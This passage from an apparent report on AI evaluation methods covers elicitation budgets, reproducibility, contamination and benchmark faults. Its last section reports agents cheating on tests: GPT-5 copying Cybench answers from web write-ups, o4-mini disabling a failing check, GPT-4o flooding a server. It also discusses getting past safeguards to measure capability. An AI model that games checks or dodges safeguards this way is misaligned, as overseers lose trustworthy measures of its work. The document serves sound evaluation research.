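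The Network recommends grading every model the same way, but letting the purpose of the test determine how strict the rules for prompts and settings are. An insurer that can't change its prompt should test every model with that prompt. To measure what models are capable of, it is better to put equal effort into prompting each one. The insurer could try the same number of prompts for each model on the same tuning items, then use each model's best prompt in the final run.

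To compare models at equal effort, evaluators need a unit of effort. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, and they measure those budgets in tokens. That suits research on how well models use additional computation. A buyer would do better to measure in dollars, because a model that needs twice as many tokens may cost a quarter as much per token.

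How models spend an equal budget can also change the gap between them. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from splitting a budget across ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts than with a single long one. An evaluator who allows only short attempts could therefore underestimate how much models have improved.

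### Safeguards on or off

Because refusals can hide ability, evaluators would usually prefer to test capability without safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 70 out of 100 hacking tasks, attempts the other 30 and completes 24. With its safeguards removed, it completes 75. The 24% is what an ordinary user would get by asking plainly, and the 75% is closer to what a thief with a copy of the model could get. Leaving out the refusals would give 80% (24 out of 30), but that could overstate or understate the model's ability, because the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

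Outside evaluators can't always get a version of the model without safeguards. They may then have to look for wordings that get past its refusals, and if the model still fails a task, it may lack the ability or they may not have found the right wording. The Network asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on, justify the choice, and describe any attempts to get round them and what effect those attempts had. Where both versions are available, it makes sense to publish both scores, since a large gap shows that much depends on the safeguards working.

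### How much effort is enough

Evaluators could stop when more effort no longer raises the score. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether additional computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Even when a score levels off, the scaffold may be what is limiting the model, so evaluators can reasonably claim only that more tokens don't help with that scaffold.

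Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure should fall as the budget grows, then rise once agents spend most of the extra tokens on hopeless attempts, and AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget. That works for estimating whether an attack would be worth the money, but it can set too small a budget for a test of capability. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The small budget uses at most 40 million tokens per success, while the large one uses at least 117 million, even if every successful attempt finishes immediately. An evaluator who chose the budget with the lower cost per success would report a 5% success rate, although the model can reach 30% with more tokens.

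Apollo Research has suggested reporting how much effort it took to bring out a behaviour, for example as the amount of computation needed before it first appears. This would be more useful than reporting only whether a model can do something, because readers could compare the effort with a particular attacker's resources. The measure would also need to include human work, since a week of an expert's time may matter more than any number of tokens.

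The EU's code of practice asks developers to match the effort of likely misusers, so whether evaluators should match a well-funded misuser is partly a legal question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75% on a similar criterion. The framework linked elicitation to the resources of likely attackers and listed techniques such as fine-tuning. But it didn't specify what resources the developer assumed those attackers had, so nobody can check whether the developer tried hard enough.

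Evaluators can match an attacker's token use more easily than an attacker's skill and time. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, which most evaluators can afford. But a government agency could assign specialists to fine-tune a stolen model for a year, and no evaluator with 20 working days can reproduce that. AISI also points out that attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power, so a single level of effort can't represent them all.

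If evaluators test only at the highest level, experts can supply the ability they are trying to measure. If a virologist's prompt sets out each step of a procedure, the model's success shows mainly that the virologist knew the steps. METR's guidelines set a sensible limit. Evaluators may give advice that would help on almost any task, such as how the tools work, but if a model needs a fact or hint specific to one task, they should count that as a real failure.

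A better approach is to test at several spending levels and state which kind of attacker each represents. Suppose a model completes 3% of a set of attacks at $1 per attempt, 20% at $10 and 45% at $100. The 3% figure is the most relevant to an amateur, and the 45% figure to a well-funded criminal group. The higher figures also help with forecasting, since AISI expects the cost per token to keep falling. If prices fell by 90%, an amateur spending $1 per attempt could complete 20% of the attacks.

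The amount of effort should also depend on whether the developer can still control the model after release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that developers should publish capability results as lower bounds, describe the elicitation behind them, and keep monitoring models that they run on their own servers. If an outsider finds a much better scaffold for a model run this way, the developer can add restrictions or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights for anyone to download can't do either, so it should try much harder to bring out the model's abilities before release.

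## Reproducibility: whether others can get the same result

Suppose the insurance company publishes its score of 74% and a rival doubts it. The rival could rerun the test with the insurer's code, items and settings. It could repeat the test with new code written from the description in the insurer's report. Or it could write new items about policies and losses and see whether they lead to the same conclusion about the model.

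People call all of these "reproducing" a result, but each shows something different. If the insurer's answer key is wrong on ten items, a rerun will be wrong on the same ten, so a matching score shows only that the insurer reported what it found. A match from newly written code also shows that the report described the test well enough and that the score didn't come from a bug in the insurer's program. Only new items can show that the conclusion holds beyond the original 200. The European Commission's definition of reproducibility covers only reruns, so a company could meet it with a badly flawed test.

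### Variation at temperature zero

Rerunning a model at temperature zero often gives different answers, even though the model always picks the word with the highest score. This happens because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it rounds down to 1,000 after adding each 4. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, explains that the order changes with the hardware and with how many requests the computer is processing together. When two words have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

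According to *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Software that removed the effect of batching made all 1,000 identical. But forcing a model to give identical answers reduces its speed by about a third, and companies that host models don't guarantee identical answers.

Eighty different wordings don't necessarily produce 80 different scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation matters most for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for words the model is nearly certain about. It concludes that a gap between two models on a benchmark is more likely to come from a difference between the models than from this variation. Evaluators can also average out the variation by repeating the test.

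### Differences that repeated runs don't reveal

Repeating a test doesn't help when the software differs. An *inference engine* is the program that loads a trained model and generates its answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five downloadable models on four benchmarks, using five popular engines and a standard reference program. They kept the prompts and hardware the same and set the temperature to zero. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst programs' scores was 3.3 percentage points. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small DeepSeek model that solved 78.5% of GSM8K problems with the reference program and 61.9% with an engine called Ollama.

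Neither score varied over twelve runs, so an evaluator who repeated the test with only one engine could have reported a margin of error far too small to include the other engine's score.

Most of the largest gap came from Ollama's default settings, which penalised the model for repeating words and added an extra marker at the start of each prompt. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker by 7.4. Anyone who knows about such defaults can correct them, but the effects of rounding are harder to remove. Changing one low-level feature could move a score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.5 points, or seven questions out of 198.

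In 19 of 20 cases, the engine kept the models in the same order as the reference program, mainly because their scores were already far apart. All five models were much smaller than the most advanced ones, for which the gaps could be larger or smaller.

Readers often can't tell which engine a researcher used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had run models on their own machines. Only about 43% linked to a code repository that listed the software needed to run it. Among the papers with no code, 36% named the engine.

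### Hosted models that change

Evaluators who rent access to a model have even less control. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that companies hosting the same downloadable model can set it up differently, so its name isn't enough to identify what someone tested. With a closed model, the developer can also change what the name refers to without announcing it. If the developer retires the model, nobody outside the company can rerun the test. Pape and colleagues advise evaluators to record the provider, the exact model identifier, the date and any version code the service returns, and to treat the result as true of that time.

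A developer may also serve different versions to different customers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with their APIs, the channels that other programs use. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks, five times each, and submitted each question to both channels within seconds. Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions and varying the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. The providers don't generally disclose which version answers in the chat, so Wang and colleagues compared it with the closest API model they could identify, and some of the gap may come from differences between the two models. Either way, a rival who checked the insurer's API score through the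 chat page could get a lower number even if neither had made a mistake.

### Choices the report leaves out

Someone who repeats a test independently has to fill in whatever the report doesn't specify. As Apollo's essay noted, the prompt's format alone can change a score a great deal. Errors in scoring code can also change it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an overly strict grader in another agent benchmark, CORE-Bench, that led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. Two teams that used the same faulty code would have got the same wrong result.

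In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to settings but couldn't say which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt or temperature.

Gaps that large may be unusual. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own for models from 2023 to 2025, most matched closely. This is reassuring for multiple-choice tests, but less so for agent benchmarks, because they also need a scaffold, and Epoch AI found that scaffolds greatly affect the results.

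### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues' audit found that most published scores lack information needed to reproduce them. As of June 2026, their database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They counted a result as reproducible if its record gave the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, the record also had to give the testing software, the plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 17% on average.

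A missing field doesn't prove that the evaluator withheld the setting. Many records come from leaderboards or automatic conversion of other files, so a temperature given in the text of a paper may be missing from the database. Some reasoning models also have a fixed temperature, as *M-GATE* notes, so the evaluator can't choose one.

A complete record doesn't make a test repeatable either. The required fields leave out the inference engine, so two of Pape and colleagues' setups could both have had complete records and still produced scores 16.6 points apart. On the project's website, *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the EvalEval Coalition now asks developers for more details, including the reasoning budget, the version of the testing software and the number of attempts.

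The audit also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation. This figure probably understates what benchmark makers have written, because the documentation comes largely from automatically generated summaries, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a summary and 11% complete for the rest.

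For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several had, Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement if

(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05

On a scale from 0% to 100%, that means a gap of more than five points. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, a gap of 14.2 points.

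Scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter. Presumably many of those reporters had used different metrics, so their scores couldn't be compared. The 51.9% is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but the 181 cases are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the database.

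The threshold is also the same whatever the size of the test. The model in the earlier example averages 80% on 198 items and is unsure about 40% of them. If two teams each ran that test once in exactly the same way, their scores would have about a one in eight chance of differing by more than five points. On a benchmark with 10,000 items, a gap of four points would almost certainly have a cause other than chance, but the audit wouldn't flag it.

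Some of the disagreements could come from treating different models or benchmarks as the same one. The program that matches names across sources correctly matched 98.3% of models in a sample, but only 77.4% of benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may well have tested different models.

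### Joint testing by government institutes

Government institutes are well placed to find out why scores differ, because they can share code and test items privately. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in November 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a second exercise, members of the Network tested two downloadable models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, as did the reliability of the LLM judges when compared with human graders. The institutes concluded that such tests need translations that suit the local culture, better-tested prompts for the LLM judges and clearer instructions for the human graders.

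*Improving methodologies for agentic evaluations across domains* (Seah et al., 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes were mainly studying how to run such tests and were less concerned with comparing the models.

These exercises revealed problems with the methods, but they don't show how often two institutes would get the same score on the same test. Institutes could measure this by each running the same test twice, first from the written report alone and then with shared code. If their scores differed the first time and agreed the second, the report must have left out something important.

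### Reading the logs

To find out why two scores differ, an evaluator usually has to read the logs, the records of everything the model received, did and produced. Reading logs can also reveal that a score is wrong even when other evaluators can reproduce it. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had LLM judges compare the logs with the official answers, and then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an official answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. After finishing, they discovered that another group had already found many of the same faults, which is good evidence that the faults are real.

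When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark, the average share of tasks that 13 agents completed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by about half. But the two averages imply that the agents completed only 1.6% of the faulty tasks all five times, and removing the half of a test on which agents score near zero will nearly double their average. Someone would have to repair the faulty tasks and run the test again to learn how the agents would do on them.

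Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, offer a procedure. The team includes staff of the British and American institutes, METR and RAND. Evaluators should:

1. decide what they want to learn;
2. organise the logs;
3. read some of them;
4. narrow the question;
5. build a *scanner*, a program or LLM judge that looks for one pattern;
6. check the scanner against human labels;
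7. analyse the results statistically.

Dubois and colleagues give the example of a surprisingly low score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. They read a few logs and found that the agent sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, because models refuse in different ways. The team therefore had an LLM judge sort the logs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first the judge sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the log. Dubois and colleagues also advise evaluators to read some of the logs that a scanner didn't flag, which is the only way to find out what it misses.

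Critics object that using an automatic scanner to check logs is expensive and replaces one unreliable automatic grader with another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing a long task, and that evaluators learn more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. Their reply is plausible for obvious problems, such as a crashed tool, but the scanner needs as much checking as any other judge when the problem is subtle, such as whether an agent understood that it was breaking a rule.

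### How much to disclose

Outsiders can do this work only if evaluators release the data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that every published score should come with the items, the test conditions, the model's responses and the score for each response, "whenever legally and ethically feasible". It argues mainly that faulty items, leaked items and misleading labels are nearly impossible to detect from a total score. To show that the proposal is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models in one format. Epoch AI already publishes the prompt, answer and score for each question in its own tests.

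The argument against full release is that it can cause harm and ruin the test. A log of a successful cyberattack can show others how to carry out another, and developers may train models on published test items, deliberately or not. ISED's proposal for the Network makes openness the default but would have evaluators withhold dangerous material, methods of getting past safeguards, and test sets that could leak. It suggests three levels of detail: one for the public, one for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and one for the developer, who needs to know about vulnerabilities to fix them. When evaluators can't publish a dataset, they can describe how they built and checked it and give invented examples.

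The two proposals conflict over how many test items to publish. ISED argues that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion, because withholding a few won't do much when developers can generate new training data from the published ones. The case for item-level release depends partly on letting anyone read the questions. Evaluators can satisfy much of both proposals by releasing different kinds of data separately.

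| What the evaluator releases | What outsiders can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total score and settings | Whether a rerun gives the same total | Very little |
| Right or wrong for each numbered item and run | The scoring formula, the margin of error, paired comparisons, items with strange results | Very little |
| Items and answer key | Wrong answers, ambiguous questions, missing topics | Leaks into training data; misuse of dangerous items |
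| Full logs | Grading errors, broken tools, refusals, cheating | Both of the above; exposure of private data and trade secrets |

The second row offers the most for the least risk. If the insurer published a grid of results for 200 numbered items across five runs, its rival could recalculate the score under all four formulas and compare another model item by item. The rival would still need the text to discover that most items with the word "excluded" have the same answer. The insurer could let a few outside reviewers check for such patterns under an agreement not to share the items. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend removing private details from logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

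Evaluators should also set a time limit on secrecy where possible. Once they retire a test, leaks matter much less, and the only good reasons to still withhold its items are that publishing them would be dangerous or would violate someone's privacy.

### Reporting standards

Several groups have written standards for what an evaluation report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers chemical and biological tests in detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general template that covers the circumstances of a test as well as its method. Each report would state who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It would also give reasons, assumptions and limitations for each of these items.

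Anyone trying to repeat a test needs to know what access the evaluators had to the model. A team that can use only the public version, with its safeguards on, can't check a score from a version without them. Reports often left this information out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Reporting may have improved since then. The scores measure only how fully a report describes the work, so a team that explained why nobody had reviewed its methods could get a 2 for review.

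ISED warns that overly rigid templates can encourage gaming, and Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a completed form as proof of a good test. Forms also take time to fill in, and evaluators have often ignored earlier ones. Testing software already stores many of the settings these standards cover, so evaluators could publish its configuration file with each score. They could then use the written report only for what the software can't record, such as who paid for the test.

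## Contamination and shortcuts: scores earned without the ability

Even a reproducible score can be a poor measure of a model's ability, because the model may have seen the answers before the test or found them during it. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If the insurance company's 200 items leaked onto the web and a model learned from them, the model's score might rise from 74% to 90% even though it handled real claims no better.

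Training on similar tasks also raises scores. A developer that trains a model on 10,000 other insurance claims will probably improve its answers to new claims too. The insurer would welcome that, but the score would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of general legal reasoning. *Saturation*, where scores are too high to separate the best models, can happen even on an uncontaminated test because models improve. A *shortcut* is a way of passing without the ability being tested, such as looking up the answer or tampering with the scoring code during the test. Models can take shortcuts on newly written items too.

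In borderline cases, it helps to ask whether what the model saw would also help it with a new item that tests the same ability. A blog post might retell one of the insurer's items, about a burst pipe, with new names and amounts but the same clause and answer. That is contamination, even though no sentence matches, because the post helps with that item and hardly any other. A textbook chapter on burst pipes, written by someone who never saw the test, counts as ordinary learning material because it helps with all such claims.

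Seeing a translation of a test item also gives away the answer if the model can transfer what it learned between languages. This does the most harm in multilingual tests, where a model that has seen the English items may do well on the Telugu versions, hiding its weakness in Telugu.

Public discussion of a solution is the hardest case of contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.2 had to change Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task never explicitly asked for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. A human programmer could legitimately have learned this from the release notes, but the task was to write the change before those notes existed, so the model's score was too high.

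### How to detect contamination

The oldest method is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test, such as a run of 13 identical words. This takes little compute and catches exact copies, but it misses paraphrases and translations. It also wrongly flags items that quote a standard policy clause found on thousands of websites. Usually only the developer can run the search, because few developers publish their training data. Benchmark makers can help by putting a *canary string*, a unique line of characters, in their files so that developers can find and remove them. Some leakage is inevitable even after filtering, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the checks Anthropic made on its Claude Mythos Preview model.

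Outsiders can use memorisation probes, which try to get a model to recite an item or its solution. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away the details.

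The three examples OpenAI published differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number. It produced the gist of the bug report and the exact corrected line of code, which it could hardly have guessed.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a bug report and recalled the exact condition that the fix had added. But it put the condition a few lines too early, where it would block logins on sites that identify users by, say, an email address.
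- Claude Opus 4.5 recited four lines of code and the comment above them. The fix had deleted these lines, so they were in the version of the code that every model receives at the start of the task. Reciting them shows that the model knew the project, but is weak evidence that it knew the solution.

A probe that tests whether a model can recite benchmark items can miss contamination, since a model may benefit from an item it can't recite. Even if the model can recite an item, that doesn't show how much contamination raised its score, because it might have solved the task anyway.

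Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on items published before and after its training data ends. Suppose the insurer's model gets 85 of 100 old items right and 78 of 100 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the seven-point gap could be due to chance. The new items might also be harder, which the insurer could check by giving both sets to a model trained before either existed. If that model also does seven points worse on the new items, contamination is an unlikely explanation.

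Rewriting the whole benchmark with new problems gives a cleaner comparison. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, had people write GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems matched to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people got the problems right. Some models, including some from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems also tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems, so they had also learned some mathematics.

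Writing a fresh copy of a benchmark is expensive, and comparing scores on the two versions is only as reliable as the match in their difficulty. The comparison also can't detect training on similar tasks, because that raises the score on both versions.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. The tests check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. Many tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. Scores on the resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

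In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining seven had other problems.

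If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

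OpenAI's evidence for faulty tests is stronger than its evidence on contamination. OpenAI counts the faults but doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorised, or what the models would have scored without those tasks. Its probes do show contamination in models from three competing developers.

Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejected the general argument that benchmarks built from public data are invalid, though he didn't name OpenAI. He pointed out that models at first scored around 0% on such benchmarks, which they would not have done if they had memorised the answers. This is a good argument against the view that public data makes a score meaningless, since the early models had presumably seen much of the same code. But it doesn't show that later models, which are larger and have trained on more discussion of these projects, gain nothing from memory. Skill could account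 for most of a rise from near zero to 80%, and recall for most of the last few points.

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Even if the model solved all 418 tasks in which OpenAI had found no serious fault, it must also have solved at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered what the tests required or guessed it from the project's conventions, or some of the tasks may have been easier to solve than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

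Anthropic argued that contamination did not explain the model's improvement. *Benchmark Contamination* describes how Anthropic used a Claude model to compare each solution with the official one and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. The estimate gave weight to copied code and distinctive comments but discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. This check is sensible, but it would probably miss a solution whose only memorised part was the name "get_annotation", and on the faulty tasks that name alone could decide the result.

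Others left the benchmark because of saturation. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro as models approached the ceiling of earlier tests.

SWE-bench Pro didn't last long either. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. In two separate reviews of those tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding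 test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

The second audit also found some tests so lenient that incomplete fixes passed. The first audit was unlikely to find these because it covered only tasks that a model often failed, and a lenient test rarely produces failures. But leniency can't account for all the suspicious successes on SWE-bench Pro. In their review, the agents judged 200 tasks broken but put only about 30 in the lenient category. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, which must include at least 56 of the 200.

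### Private, renewed and blind tests

Contamination has three common remedies. The first is to keep test items private, and OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write privately. The second is to replace the items regularly, so that the questions are newer than the models' training data. The third is for a government body to hold the items and run the test itself, as NIST has begun to do on a small scale with its AITE programme.

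| Remedy | Trust | Checking | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Readers rely on the owner to keep the items secret and treat developers equally | Outsiders can't find faulty items | Low until something leaks |
| Renewed items | Little needed if old items become public | Outsiders can check each edition, but only afterwards | High, and each edition may differ in difficulty |
| Government-held blind tests | Readers and developers rely on the institute | Only the institute and its chosen reviewers can check | Public money, secure computers and staff |

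Keeping a benchmark private makes its errors harder to find. OpenAI could audit both coding benchmarks because their tasks were public, and users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents were reading future fixes in the projects' histories. If 30% of a private benchmark's tasks were faulty, outsiders might never know. A confidential outside review, like the one suggested earlier for the insurer's items, seems a minimum for any private test that affects a model's release.

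A private test can also leak through normal use. When an evaluator sends items to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives them, and only a contract prevents it from keeping them. Running the model on the evaluator's computers avoids this, but developers of closed models rarely allow it. Keeping items private also doesn't stop models from improving, which may be why the analysis of 60 benchmarks mentioned earlier found that privacy gave no robust protection against saturation.

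Renewing the test avoids most of these problems but takes a lot of work. If each item takes three hours to write and check, the insurer would need 2,400 hours a year to produce a new set of 200 every quarter. It would also have to repeat some old items in each edition, or test the same older model on both the old and new sets, to tell whether a lower score meant a weaker model or a harder set.

### A simulation of private holdouts

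Private items can also change what a test measures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 monthly rounds of a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's model had a level of ability in each of six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. The 13 benchmarks and the customer groups each weighted these areas differently. Language models made the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders, while fixed rules determined the scores and the customers' choices.

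The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resembled what that benchmark tested. When they switched all 13 benchmarks from public to private items, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs.

The cause was a difference between the private items and the public ones. The researchers assumed that the private items would weight the six areas slightly differently. The resulting change in a model's score is the sum, over all areas, of

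ability × (private weight − public weight)

A simplified version of the clinical benchmark, with mostly invented numbers, shows the effect. The public items give 65% of the weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A model with 50 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning scores 60.5. If the private items weight the two equally, it scores 65. The model hasn't changed, so its customers' satisfaction stays at 55, and the gap between score and satisfaction widens from 5.5 points to 10. If the model were stronger in knowledge, the same change would lower its score. In the simulation, developers had put more effort into reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, so private tests of knowledge gave them credit for reasoning instead.

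When Dave and colleagues gave the private items the same weights as the public ones, the pattern disappeared, so secrecy alone did not produce it. The three benchmarks also depended on the researchers' choices. When the opening benchmarks included a test of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in runs where all decisions followed fixed rules. When the researchers counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction.

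A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible and which assumptions it needs, but not how often real private tests have the problem, because the researchers set the weights by hand and defined satisfaction themselves. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. Evaluators could test this hypothesis by giving public and private items to models trained before either set existed. If the two sets ranked those models more differently than chance would explain, they would probably be measuring different things.

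### Agents that look up answers or fool the grader

An agent with tools can take shortcuts even if its training data is clean. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US institute CAISI reported on their search of the institute's old test logs for cheating. They count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator built it. They call finding the answer during a test *solution contamination*, which is easy to confuse with contamination of the training data. They call fooling the scoring program *grader gaming*.

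CAISI found both contamination and shortcuts in its evaluations. In Cybench, where the goal is to find a secret string by hacking, GPT-5 searched the web for other people's write-ups and submitted the string it found there. In a task that required exploiting a particular software flaw to make a server hang, GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. In another task, o4-mini disabled a failing check in a program instead of fixing the problem.

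Successful cheating was rare in these logs, at 0.3% for Cybench, 0.1% and 0.2% for the two kinds of cheating on SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark with the server. Failed attempts were much more common. For instance, every model tried to guess the secret string in at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives three main pieces of advice, the first of which is to review transcripts with the help of AI models. It suggests starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, then having people remove the false alarms. The AI reviewers did better when they knew the intended solution and had examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. However, distributing a benchmark's solutions for this purpose makes them easier to leak.

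Evaluators should also close loopholes and state the rules clearly. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, while its hacking tests allow software installation and access to approved websites. Tighter limits would prevent more cheating but could also hide ability, since real programmers and hackers use the internet. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench prohibited models from looking up any further information about a flaw. The new ones let a model download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but not look up a finished attack. If a model breaks a rule, the evaluator should discard the attempt or mark it as a failure. Otherwise, models that obey the rules are at a disadvantage.

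The last recommendation is for benchmark makers to specify which tools and internet access an agent should have. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered this only by reading their transcripts.

### Why cheating rates differ

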